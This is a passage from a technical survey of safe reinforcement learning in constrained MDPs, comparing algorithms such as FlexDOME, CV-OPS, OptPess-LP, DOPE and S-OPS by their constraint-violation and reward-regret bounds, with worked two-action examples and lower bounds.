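### A margin that covers every episode

To stop the positive total from growing, the margin must exceed the agent's error in almost every single episode.

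The agent that acts with probability $0.5/\hat c$, where $\hat c$ is its plain estimate of the cost, makes this easy to calculate. It typically misses the threshold by $0.32/\sqrt k$, which we can call one standard error. Now let it aim below the threshold by a multiple of that error. Each unit of margin costs 1.25 units of reward, the value of the optimal multiplier. Under a normal approximation, the expected totals are:

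| Margin in episode $k$ | Positive total after 10,000 episodes | After 1 million | Reward regret after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 250 | about 0 |
| 2 standard errors | 0.5 | 5 | 158 |
| $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ standard errors | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 300 |

A margin of two standard errors reduces the total positive violation by 98 percent, but the total still grows like $\sqrt K$ because the same small share of episodes exceeds the threshold at every stage. When the margin includes the logarithmic factor, the chance of exceeding the threshold falls quickly enough for the total to stay finite. The reward regret remains close to $\sqrt K$.

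The shrinking margin works because the agent's policy stays within a small, shrinking distance of its target. With a standard primal-dual algorithm, the policy may oscillate far from the target however much data it has, so the margin would have to be as large as the oscillations and could never shrink.

### FlexDOME

FlexDOME, the algorithm in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, therefore combines a margin with the regularised updates of Müller and colleagues, which damp the swings. The regularisation strength $\mu_k$, the step size and the margin all shrink during the run:

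$$\mu_k = k^{-1/6}, \qquad \eta_k = k^{-5/6}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \propto k^{-1/6}\,\bigl(\ln(4SAHk/\delta)\bigr)^{1/4}.$$

The proof follows the distance $\Phi_k$ between the current policy and multiplier and the solution of the regularised, tightened problem. Once the margin is below half the slack, the positive violation in episode $k$ is at most

$$\max\Bigl\{0,\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k} + \frac{4H}{\text{slack}}\,\mu_k - \varepsilon_k\Bigr\}.$$

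Four sources of error stand against the margin:

| Source of error | Rate at which its effect shrinks |
|---|---|
| Distance from the solution at the start | $k^{-1/2}$ |
| Finite size of the updates | $k^{-1/3}$ |
| Estimated rewards, costs and transitions | $k^{-1/6}$, with a logarithmic factor |
| Bias from the regularisation | $k^{-1/6}$ |

The margin must shrink no faster than the slowest of these errors. For errors that shrink faster than $k^{-1/6}$, any margin of order $k^{-1/6}$ is large enough after finitely many episodes. For the estimation error and the bias, which shrink at the same rate as the margin, the constants must also be large enough.

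The exponent $1/6$ comes from balancing the effect of estimation errors on the violation against the bias. The effect of old errors on $\Phi_k$ fades by a fraction $\eta_k\mu_k$ per episode. If this product shrank faster than $1/k$, the effect of the starting point would never fade away, so the algorithm sets the product to $1/k$. With $\mu_k = k^{-b}$, the step size is then $k^{b-1}$. Estimation errors add up to order $\sqrt k$ and enter $\Phi_k$ multiplied by the step size, which gives $k^{b-1/2}$. Their effect on the violation is the square root of that, $k^{(b-1/2)/2}$. Setting this equal to the bias $k^{-b}$ gives $b = 1/6$.

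FlexDOME's margin shrinks much more slowly than the simple agent's $1/\sqrt k$ because of the square root that appears when the proof converts the distance between two policies into a difference in cost. The paper describes the exponents as the best balance within this framework, and says that changing the rates alone would not bring the regret down to $\sqrt K$. This limit comes from the method of proof, and it is still an open question whether the algorithm itself would work with a smaller margin.

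### A near-constant total and its price

The theorem bounds FlexDOME's positive total by $\tilde O(1)$ and its reward regret by $\tilde O(K^{5/6})$, without letting good episodes cancel bad ones in either sum. The loss of reward comes from the safety margin, which shrinks like $k^{-1/6}$ and so adds up to order $K^{5/6}$ over $K$ episodes. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt K$. The average loss per episode falls only like $K^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes.

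The $\tilde O(1)$ can include logarithmic growth because the bound on the estimation error contains $\ln K$, while the margin contains only $\ln k$. Early in a long run, the margin may therefore be smaller than the error it has to cover. Putting $\ln K$ into the margin would fix this, but the margin would then take longer to fall below half the slack. That initial phase would lengthen like $(\ln K)^{3/2}$, and the proof allows the largest possible violation in each of its episodes. A bound of this form is about 1.8 times larger for a billion episodes than for a million.

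FlexDOME requires the value of the slack, but not a known strictly safe policy. The slack appears in both the cap on its multiplier, $4H/\text{slack}$, and the constant in its margin. It must cover all constraints at once, so when there are several, the tightest one sets its value.

A separate theorem covers the final policy. If the user sets the step size, regularisation and margin to suit a small target error $\epsilon$, then after on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}\ln(1/\epsilon)$ episodes the current policy satisfies every constraint and comes within order $\epsilon$ of the best reward. This is useful to someone who wants to stop learning and keep the last policy, because most of the stronger rates for reward hold only for an average over past policies. However, it takes many episodes, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the required number by more than 16.

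### The experiments with FlexDOME

The experiments use randomly generated CMDPs with 20 states, five actions, five steps and one constraint, built so that reward and constraint conflict. They compare FlexDOME with the standard primal-dual algorithm and with Kitamura and colleagues' regularised algorithm, and average the results over five random seeds. In one setting the threshold is fixed, and in the other the agent must estimate it from noisy observations.

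With the noisy threshold, only FlexDOME's violations stayed near zero, so its total positive violation levelled off while the other two algorithms' totals kept growing. It kept this advantage with a fixed threshold, though it lost slightly more reward than Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm. The swings returned when the regularisation was removed, which supports the argument that a margin works only if the policies are stable. A version given the true threshold performed about the same as the version that estimated it.

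These runs used the theoretical margin multiplied by $10^{-5}$, which the paper explains as a way to avoid excessive caution and speed up convergence. With a slack of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the unscaled margin is about 42,000 in the first episode, although the constraint value of any policy lies between 0 and 5. The scaled margin is about 0.4. The results show that a modest, shrinking margin can work together with regularisation on small random problems, but they do not test the theorem, because its proof needs the full margin.

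### Finding a safe policy first

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* also achieves a constant positive total, using a different method that needs less prior knowledge. Its algorithm, CV-OPS, requires only that some strictly safe policy exists, and the user doesn't have to supply that policy or its slack. Rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as long as the costs keep the same distribution.

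CV-OPS starts with a search that ignores reward and aims only to satisfy the constraints. One learning algorithm chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the violations, and another shifts the weights towards whichever constraint the policies violate most. The search stops when the total amount by which the policies have stayed below the thresholds is large enough compared with the learning errors and the noise in the observed costs. It takes on the order of $1/\rho^4$ episodes, where $\rho$ is the largest slack that any policy has on all constraints at once, so halving $\rho$ can make the search 16 times as long. The paper notes that the order would be $1/\rho^2$ if the policy learner's guarantee had no logarithmic factor.

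Picking one of the policies from the search at random then gives a strictly safe policy. CV-OPS estimates this policy's slack as the average observed slack minus an allowance for noise. With high probability, the estimate is at least half of $\rho$ and no higher than the true slack. From then on, CV-OPS uses the policy as a safe fallback for an algorithm that satisfies the constraints in every episode. All violations therefore occur during the search, whose length does not depend on $K$.

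In the two-action example, the agent would quickly learn to wait, but the search would have to continue until the accumulated slack exceeded the required amount. At $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance for noise alone would make the search last about 1,500 episodes. The theorem's constant counts the largest possible violation for each of these episodes, although the agent would wait in most of them and violate nothing. The constant therefore overstates the violation in this example, where the main drawback of the search is lost reward.

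The reward regret of CV-OPS is of order $\sqrt K$, with a factor of $1/\rho^2$ when $\rho$ is below 1. The theorem uses the signed version of regret, but this makes little difference if the rewards have a fixed distribution. Every policy after the search is safe, and no safe policy can beat the best safe policy, so there are no gains to offset later losses.

| Algorithm | Total with a bound | Growth of that total | Reward regret | Knowledge of the safe policy |
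|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | signed | constant | $\sqrt K$ | its cost |
| FlexDOME | positive | constant up to logarithms | $K^{5/6}$ | its slack |
| CV-OPS | positive | constant | $\sqrt K$ | only that it exists |

CV-OPS does better than FlexDOME on these measures and assumes less. The claim that FlexDOME is first covers only primal-dual algorithms that also guarantee the quality of the last policy. FlexDOME does need less computation, because it evaluates and adjusts its current policy, whereas CV-OPS, once its search is over, must solve an optimisation problem over all occupancy measures after each episode.

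## Zero violation from a known safe policy

CV-OPS violates the constraint only while it searches for a strictly safe policy. An agent that starts with such a policy can avoid violations altogether. OptPess-LP, the other algorithm by Liu and colleagues, does this by raising the cost estimates that OptCMDP lowers. The estimated cost of an unfamiliar action is then probably too high, so the agent uses the action sparingly until more data bring the estimate down.

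### Two phases of OptPess-LP

The user supplies a strictly safe policy $\pi^0$ and its expected cost $c^0$. In a hospital, $\pi^0$ might be a low standard dose that doctors have used for years. Before each episode, the algorithm computes a pessimistic cost for every state, action and step,

$$\hat c + (1+HS)\,w, \qquad w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(16S^2AHK/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat c$ is the average observed cost and $n$ the number of visits. It then estimates the total cost of $\pi^0$ from these numbers and the average transition probabilities.

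The agent runs $\pi^0$ if the estimated cost of $\pi^0$ is at or above $(\tau + c^0)/2$, the midpoint between $c^0$ and the threshold. Early on, this estimate is too high, even though the user knows that $\pi^0$ is safe. Running $\pi^0$ yields data only about the states and actions it visits, but those data lower the estimate.

Once the estimate is below the midpoint, the agent considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most $\tau$ and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. At least half of the slack is available for trying other actions, and the first new policies are typically $\pi^0$ mixed with a small amount of another policy. The agent finds the best candidate with a linear programme of about $SAH$ variables, as in OptCMDP-bonus.

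The user doesn't need the exact value of $c^0$, because any upper bound below the threshold works. Without such a bound, the agent can first run $\pi^0$ until its average observed cost is clearly below the threshold. In the two-action example with 10,000 planned episodes and a 5 percent chance of error, this takes at most about 830 episodes. The published formula looks too favourable for longer episodes, because its estimation error shrinks as $H$ grows, which suits an average cost per step but not a total over $H$ steps.

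### Why the chosen policies are safe

While the confidence intervals hold, the average cost of an action is off by at most $w$, and so is the estimated probability of each next state. A wrong transition can misjudge the remaining cost by at most $H$, so the $S$ possible next states together contribute an error of at most $HSw$. The pessimistic cost includes an allowance of $w$ for the first error and $HSw$ for the second. For any policy $\pi$, adding up the steps gives

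$$\text{pessimistic cost of } \pi \;-\; V_c(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^{H} (HSw - HSw)\Bigr] = 0 .$$

The true cost is therefore never above the pessimistic one, and a policy that passes the test with pessimistic costs satisfies the real constraint.

This holds for all policies at once, so maximising reward cannot lead the algorithm to choose a policy whose cost it has underestimated, which does happen in OptCMDP.

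### Larger reward bonuses

Pessimism about cost discourages exploration. Suppose that, in a variant of the example, the agent knows one action well, with reward 0.7 and cost 0.8, and has hardly tried another with reward 1 and the same cost. If the confidence interval triples the second action's apparent cost, the threshold allows the agent to use it only a third as often. The second action's apparent reward must then be three times the first's to earn as much within the same budget. With an ordinary bonus, the agent might stay with the first action and never collect the data that would correct its estimate of the second.

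OptPess-LP therefore adds a larger bonus to the estimated rewards, $\alpha_r w$, with

$$\alpha_r = (1+HS)\Bigl(1 + \frac{4H}{\text{slack}}\Bigr).$$

The factor $1+HS$ covers the usual errors in rewards and transitions. The second factor, which makes up for the pessimism about cost, is 9 in the two-action example and 81 in a problem with 20 steps and a slack of 1.

The proof shows where the second factor comes from. The best safe policy $\pi^*$ often has an expected cost right at the threshold, so its pessimistic cost is higher and the agent may not run it. OptCMDP always has $\pi^*$ among its candidates, which is how its analysis controls lost reward. Liu and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mixture that runs $\pi^*$ with probability $\gamma$ and $\pi^0$ otherwise. If pessimism raises the cost of $\pi^*$ by $E$, the mixture passes the test when

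$$\gamma = \frac{\text{slack}}{\text{slack} + 2E}.$$

The 2 appears because the pessimistic estimate may remove half of $\pi^0$'s slack. The mixture earns at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the reward of $\pi^*$, and the larger bonus is just big enough to make up the rest. The agent's chosen policy therefore has an estimated reward at least as high as the true reward of $\pi^*$. Any reward the agent loses must come from overestimating its own policy, and each visit reduces that error.

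The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy in the run violates the constraint and the reward regret is at most

$$\tilde O\Bigl(\frac{H^3}{\text{slack}}\sqrt{S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{\text{slack},\,\text{slack}^2\}}\Bigr).$$

The leading term is the same as for OptPess-PrimalDual. The second term includes the reward lost while the agent runs only $\pi^0$. For a slack below 1, that phase lasts at most on the order of $H^4S^3A/\text{slack}^2$ episodes, up to logarithms, so halving the slack can make it four times as long.

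### Lost reward in the two-action example

As in the calculation for OptCMDP, suppose the agent knows everything except the cost of acting, and its average observed cost is exactly 0.8. Waiting is the known safe policy. After acting $n$ times, the agent acts with probability

$$p = \frac{0.5}{\hat c + \beta/\sqrt n},$$

where $\beta$ is the same as for OptCMDP. The expected cost is $0.8p = 0.5 - p\beta/\sqrt n$, which is below the threshold in every episode. The unused part of the budget, $p\beta/\sqrt n$, costs 1.25 units of reward per unit. Since $n$ is eventually about $0.625k$, the agent loses about $0.99\beta/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$ and about $2\beta\sqrt K$ in total.

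| Planned episodes $K$ | OptCMDP: total violation | OptCMDP: reward regret | Pessimistic agent: total violation | Pessimistic agent: reward regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 220 | −275 | 0 | about 250 |
| 10,000 | 846 | −1,057 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | 9,960 | −12,450 | 0 | about 12,400 |

The two agents learn from the same kind of data and use equally wide intervals. OptCMDP gains reward by exceeding the threshold, while the pessimistic agent loses nearly the same amount by staying below it. The loss from learning is still of order $\sqrt K$, but it is now lost reward instead of constraint violation.

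In the run planned for 10,000 episodes, the pessimistic agent acts with a probability of 8 percent at the start and 57 percent by the end. Because no cost exceeds 1, the agent can cap its cost estimate at 1. It then acts with a probability of 50 percent from the first episode, and the lost reward falls to about 830.

With OptPess-LP's own formula and no prior knowledge of costs, the agent would have to spend about 1,000 episodes only waiting to confirm that waiting is safe enough, for a loss of about 630. Bura and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale when they implemented OptPess-LP. The algorithm kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches, and its lost reward grew linearly for many episodes before starting to level off.

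### Learning faster without violations

Two earlier methods avoided violations under stronger assumptions. AlwaysSafe, by Simão and colleagues, assumed the problem had a special structure from which it could construct a safe policy, and it had no bound on lost reward. Zheng and Ratliff (2020) proved such a bound in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, but for an agent that already knows the transition probabilities. One of their examples is a Mars rover that can predict where its moves will take it but not how hazardous each place is.

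The C-UCRL algorithm runs without restarts, and the constraint applies to the long-run average cost. In round $k$, it runs the safe policy for $h$ steps, updates its estimates, and then runs the best policy under pessimistic costs for $(k-1)h$ steps. With $h = 50$, the safe policy runs for only about 10,000 of the first million steps.

The reward regret over $T$ steps is of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithms. A rough calculation gives the same exponent. If the agent could rely only on data from the safe policy, it would have on the order of $\sqrt T$ samples, so its errors would be of order $T^{-1/4}$ and would add up to $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps. For a million steps, $T^{3/4}$ is about 31,623, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$.

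DOPE, by Bura and colleagues, keeps the $\sqrt K$ rate of OptPess-LP but reduces the bound on lost reward by a factor of $\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of states. With 100 states, the bound is ten times smaller. To achieve this, DOPE adds reward bonuses and also lets the agent choose favourable transition probabilities, as OptCMDP does, which makes it "doubly optimistic". It keeps the costs pessimistic and uses the narrower intervals for transitions that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. However, the agent has to solve the larger linear programme that OptCMDP uses.

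Being free to choose transitions makes safety harder to guarantee. The chosen and true probabilities may lie at opposite ends of the same interval, so the allowance for transition errors has to cover its full width. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this allowance for DOPE as $2H$ times the sum of the half-widths. They also point out a small gap in the proof: part of the argument requires the allowance never to grow, but an unexpected transition can widen an interval. They fix this with a slightly larger allowance that depends only on the number of visits.

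Their own algorithm, DOPE+, reduces the allowance. DOPE assumes that a wrong transition can change the remaining cost by $H$ at every step. But the total cost of an episode is at most $H$, so large changes cannot happen at every step. Yu and colleagues show that the variances of the remaining cost add up to at most $2H^2$ over an episode, whereas DOPE's assumption allows $H^3$. This replaces the factor $2H$ in the main part of the allowance with $8\sqrt H$, which is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps. DOPE+ also adds terms, one of which depends on the planned number of episodes and does not shrink during the run.

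In an experiment with three states, 30 steps and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ lost less reward than DOPE on average over five runs, and neither algorithm violated the constraint. The problem is small, but the result shows that the improvement can appear in an experiment as well as in the proof.

All these methods for unknown transitions keep separate estimates for every state. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero violation to linear function approximation, which replaces the separate estimates with a set of features shared between states. Its algorithm scores each action by its estimated reward plus $\lambda$ times its estimated safety, then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which favours higher scores but gives every action some probability. A larger $\lambda$ makes the policy more cautious. The algorithm uses bisection, repeatedly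 halving the range of possible values, to find the smallest $\lambda$ whose policy satisfies the pessimistic constraint.

The softmax avoids the primal-dual algorithms' sudden switch between always acting and always waiting. In the two-action example with known costs and a softmax temperature of 0.1, a multiplier of about 1.19 gives an acting probability of exactly 0.625, and that probability changes gradually as the multiplier changes. If even the largest permitted $\lambda$ fails the test, the agent runs the known safe policy. The paper shows that this happens only a logarithmic number of times.

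### Changing rewards and a better safe policy

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* also introduced S-OPS, which, like CV-OPS, allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes. S-OPS first picks a candidate policy using optimistic costs, so the candidate may be unsafe. It then computes a pessimistic upper bound $u$ on the candidate's cost. If $u$ exceeds the threshold, S-OPS runs the known safe policy for the whole episode with probability

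$$\frac{u - \tau}{u - c^0}$$

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost of this lottery is at most $\tau$. In the two-action example, if the candidate is to always act and its upper bound is 1, the agent runs each policy with probability 0.5.

The original analysis bounded the reward regret by order $\sqrt K/\text{slack}^2$ for a slack below 1. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* improves this to $\sqrt K/\text{slack}$ for the same algorithm. The earlier proof added up the uncertainty about every candidate as if the agent always ran it. The new proof counts this uncertainty only as often as the agent runs the candidate, and each run provides data that reduce the uncertainty.

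The paper also proposes MA-OPS for cases where the known safe policy has little slack, $d$, but some other policy has much more, up to $\rho$. MA-OPS first searches for a policy with large slack, using the same kind of lottery to satisfy the constraint during the search. The search stops when a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's slack is at least half of an optimistic estimate of $\rho$. The new policy then replaces the old one as the safe option in S-OPS. The reward regret is of order $\sqrt K/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$, so the small slack $d$ affects only a term that does not grow with $K$. For $d = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.5$ and a million episodes, the regret is 2,200, ignoring constants, compared with 100,000 for S-OPS without the search.

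A safe policy with little slack can still be a good one. In the two-action example, acting with probability 0.6125 leaves a slack of only 0.01 but earns just 0.0125 less per episode than the best safe policy. An agent that never tried anything else would lose 125 over 10,000 episodes, compared with the 1,000 lost by the pessimistic agent that started from waiting. The pessimistic agent would need about a million episodes to catch up. The bounds don't reflect this because they depend on the known policy's slack and not on its reward.

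The table gives the main term of each regret bound, omitting logarithmic factors. Each episode has $H$ steps, and there are $S$ states at each step. "Slack" refers to the slack of the known safe policy.

| Algorithm | Reward regret | Known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps | a safe policy and all transition probabilities |
| OptPess-LP | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\text{slack}$ | a strictly safe policy and a bound on its cost |
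| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\text{slack}$ | a strictly safe policy and its cost |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\text{slack}$ | a strictly safe policy and its cost |
| S-OPS, new analysis | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\text{slack}$ | a strictly safe policy and a bound on its cost |
| MA-OPS | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\rho$ | a strictly safe policy and a bound on its cost |

S-OPS matches DOPE's bound even though the rewards it receives may change arbitrarily. All of these algorithms need a known safe policy because the agent has no data when it chooses its first policy.

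### What "zero" means

For an episodic problem, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\bigl(V_c(\pi_k) \le \tau \ \text{ for all } k = 1, \dots, K\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

Zero violation limits expected costs, not the costs of individual runs. With S-OPS, the policy includes the random choice of a candidate at the start of the episode, so the violation can be zero even if the agent spends the entire episode on a candidate whose own expected cost is above the threshold. In the two-action example, this is the same as randomising between the actions, but in a long episode the agent may follow an unsafe plan from beginning to end.

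The remaining probability $\delta$ covers runs in which some confidence interval fails. In the example, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 episodes, the guarantee would allow 5 percent of runs to violate the constraint by 0.3 in every episode. The average total violation over all runs could then be as high as 150, and this limit grows linearly with $K$. Setting $\delta = 1/K$ would limit the average to 0.3 for any number of episodes. For 10,000 episodes, that widens the intervals by about 18 percent and increases the lost reward by roughly the same proportion.

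Failures in this example would occur with probability far below $\delta$. The interval extends about 14 standard errors to each side of the average, so it would almost never exclude the true cost by chance alone. A wrong assumption is a more realistic danger.

The assumption that $\pi^0$ is safe matters most for OptPess-LP. If the true cost of $\pi^0$ were above the threshold, its pessimistic cost estimate would be too, as long as the confidence intervals hold. The estimate would never fall below the midpoint, so the agent would run the unsafe policy in every episode. If waiting in the example had an expected cost of 0.6, the total violation would grow by 0.1 per episode. The data would eventually be enough to detect the mistake, but OptPess-LP has no step that checks for it.

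## Limits that no algorithm escapes

OptPess-LP and similar algorithms avoid violations because the user supplies a strictly safe policy. Without one, no algorithm can guarantee safety from the first episode and still learn well. Other lower bounds show how much reward an agent must give up, or how many more episodes it needs, to keep violations small. Many of the proofs compare two problems that look almost the same to the agent but require different behaviour.

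### Safety in the first episode

Suppose the threshold in the two-action example were 0.3, and the agent did not know which action had zero cost and which had an expected cost of 0.8. It has no data before the first episode, so its first policy is the same in both cases. That policy gives at least one of the actions a probability of 0.5 or more. If that action is the one with the higher cost, the policy's expected cost is at least 0.4, which exceeds the threshold, so no first policy is safe in both cases.

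Knowing a safe policy does not help if the policy has no slack, meaning that its expected cost equals the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the agent knows that waiting earns no reward and has an expected cost of exactly 0.5. Acting earns a reward of 1, and its expected cost is 0.4 in one problem and 0.8 in the other. In the second problem, any policy that sometimes acts exceeds the threshold, so an agent that guarantees safety with probability 0.95 can try acting in at most 5 percent of runs. Until it acts, it cannot tell the problems apart, because waiting gives the same results in both. It therefore also never acts in at least 95 percent of runs of the first problem, although always acting would be safe there. Its expected reward regret in the first problem grows linearly and is at least 9,500 after 10,000 episodes.

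Without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret while guaranteeing with high probability that every episode is safe, even in a simple multi-armed bandit. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* credits this general result to Bernasconi and co-authors (2022).

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, describe the trap more generally. In their setting, the agent starts with a set of actions it knows to be safe and may take only safe actions. They call a safe set non-expandable if knowing the constraint's exact value for every action in the set would not let the agent certify any action outside it as safe. If every action in such a set is worse than the best safe action by at least $c$, the regret over $T$ rounds is at least $cT$.

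In one example, the constraint is an unknown linear function of the action, and the agent may take only actions known to be safe. At the start, the only such action is zero. Every linear function equals zero there, so the agent observes only noise and the safe set never grows, even though the function would be easy to learn from varied data. An agent that has to keep only the sum of the constraint values sublinear can provably avoid this problem, because it may try actions that are only plausibly safe.

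A CMDP offers another way out, because its constraint applies to the policy's expected cost. An agent with a strictly safe policy can mix in a little of an untested one. How much it can mix in depends on the slack. S-OPS, the algorithm that draws lots between a candidate and the known safe policy, starts by running the candidate with probability

$$\frac{\text{slack}}{H - c^0},$$

where $c^0$ is the safe policy's expected cost. In the two-action example, a safe policy with an expected cost of 0.49 would bring this down from 50 percent, the value for waiting, to about 2 percent. With no slack it would be zero.

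### The reward price of small violations

Even when a strictly safe policy exists, an agent cannot keep violations small without losing reward. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* proves this with two one-state CMDPs. If an algorithm's total positive violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$ in the first, its reward regret in the second must be at least of order $\sqrt K/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest available slack. This bound holds with probability 3/4, minus a small allowance for runs where the violation guarantee fails.

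A version of the two-action example gives the same trade-off. The threshold is again 0.5, and waiting has reward 0 and a known expected cost of $0.5-\rho$. Acting has reward 1 and a cost of either 0 or 1. The probability of a cost of 1 is 0.5 in the "lenient" problem and 0.505 in the "strict" one. Over 10,000 episodes of acting, the average cost has a standard error of 0.005, the same as the difference between the two problems. Even an agent that always acted would misidentify the problem in roughly 31 percent of runs.

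In the strict problem, always acting gives a total violation of 50. Each episode of waiting instead of acting reduces this by $\rho + 0.005$, so an agent that may accumulate at most $V$ has to wait at least

$$\frac{50 - V}{\rho + 0.005}$$

times. In the lenient problem, always acting is safe, so each of these waits loses one unit of reward.

| Slack of waiting | Waits needed if $V = 0$ | If $V = 25$ | If $V = 50$ |
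|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 909 | 455 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

If the agent stays within its violation allowance in 95 percent of runs of the strict problem, it must wait this often in more than half the runs of the lenient one. For general $K$, if we set the difference between the problems to $1/(2\sqrt K)$, the number of waits is about $\sqrt K/(2\rho)$ when $V = 0$ and the slack is fixed. The last row is the earlier case, in which a safe policy without slack leads to linear regret.

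The last column shows why OptCMDP can have a regret bound that does not contain the slack. It allows violations of order $\sqrt K$, which is just enough to make caution unnecessary in this pair of problems. Any algorithm that keeps its violations below that order must have a factor of $1/\text{slack}$ in its worst-case regret. The original regret bound for S-OPS is larger than this lower bound because it contains $1/\text{slack}^2$ when the slack is below 1. The newer analysis in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* reduces it to order $\sqrt K/\text{slack}$. That matches the lower bound in $K$ and the slack if the known safe policy has the largest available slack, although it may still be possible to improve the factors for states and steps.

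The theorem therefore allows constant or near-constant violation. CV-OPS keeps total positive violation constant with regret of order $\sqrt K$. FlexDOME's regret bound of $K^{5/6}$ exceeds this lower bound, so the extra regret comes from the method or its analysis.

A small slack is expensive only if the safe policy also earns much less than the best one. If waiting in the second row earned 0.95 instead of 0, the 909 waits would lose only about 45 units of reward. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) makes this dependence explicit for safe linear bandits, in which reward and cost are linear functions of the chosen action. All known regret bounds for hard constraints in this setting contain the factor

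$$1 + \frac{\text{reward gap of the safe action}}{\text{slack of the safe action}},$$

which the paper calls the "price" of always being safe. In the original two-action example, the factor is 2.25 for waiting. It is also 2.25 for acting with probability 0.6125, because the slack and the reward gap are both small. Since these are upper bounds, they don't prove that every algorithm must pay this factor on every problem.

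In a one-state CMDP, the policy is a list of action probabilities, and its expected reward and cost are linear in that list. The CMDP is therefore a safe linear bandit whose permitted actions are all the possible lists of probabilities, so a lower bound for bandits of this form also holds for CMDPs.

*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) uses this connection to derive a lower bound on regret from an earlier one for safe multi-armed bandits. The derivation needs an extra argument because the multi-armed problem judges each action separately. In our example, the policy that acts with probability 0.625 has no regret, but each individual action is either above the threshold or worse than the best policy. Much of the $\sqrt K$ in the regret bounds is unrelated to safety. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) notes that lower bounds for the problem without safety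 constraints already rule out a better rate than $\sqrt T$ for its algorithm, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Episodes needed for a safe final policy

If the agent learns in a simulator, the user may care only about the policy it returns at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare two versions of this goal. In both, the returned policy must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's reward. "Relaxed feasibility" lets its expected cost exceed the threshold by up to $\varepsilon$, and "strict feasibility" does not let it exceed the threshold at all. Up to constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

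$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ episodes (relaxed)}, \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \ \text{ episodes (strict)},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest slack of any policy. The strict version takes $(H/\zeta)^2$ times as many episodes. With 20 steps and a slack of 1, that is 400 times as many; with a slack of 10, it is four times.

The extra factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$ comes from the safety margin. To return a policy with no violation, the algorithm tightens the threshold by a margin $\Delta$, and this can reduce the reward by up to $H\Delta/\zeta$. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, the margin must be of order $\zeta\varepsilon/H$, and the cost estimates must be at least that accurate. Under relaxed feasibility, an accuracy of order $\varepsilon$ is enough. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so strict feasibility requires more episodes by a factor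 of $(H/\zeta)^2$.

For the relaxed version, the algorithm loosens the threshold by $\varepsilon/2$. Every policy that satisfies the real constraint then has slack of at least $\varepsilon/2$ in the loosened problem, so the bound no longer depends on $\zeta$.

The relaxed result matches a lower bound for reinforcement learning without constraints. That bound applies here because a CMDP whose constraint never matters is an unconstrained problem. When small violations are allowed, the constraint therefore adds almost nothing to the amount of data needed, at least in the worst case.

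The evidence that the strict result is optimal is less direct. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved a lower bound of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

samples for CMDPs that run indefinitely, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Their agent can sample the next state for any state and action. According to Liu, Li and Yang, they also gave an algorithm that reaches the best possible rates in that setting, both with and without small violations.

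Liu, Li and Yang obtain a lower bound for episodes by replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $H$ in a discounted bound. They then argue that an agent without a simulator cannot do better, because anyone with a simulator could generate the same episodes and run the same algorithm. The simulator argument is sound, but the main text does not derive the replacement. Discounted bounds are stated in samples, and each episode contains $H$ samples. Transition probabilities in the episodic model may also differ from step to step, which makes learning harder. These two differences offset each other in the unconstrained case, so the replacement is plausible, but a direct proof would be stronger support.

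Strict feasibility applies to the returned policy, a random mixture of all the policies the agent ran, but not to the learning episodes. The strict version also requires the user to supply $\zeta$.

### Problems with little or no slack

The bounds that contain one over the slack $\rho$ become weaker as the slack shrinks. CV-OPS, for example, keeps its positive total below a constant of order $1/\rho^4$. Over a million episodes, $\sqrt K$ is 1,000, and ignoring other factors, the constant is smaller than this only if the slack is above about 0.18. With a slack of 0.1, the constant is 10,000.

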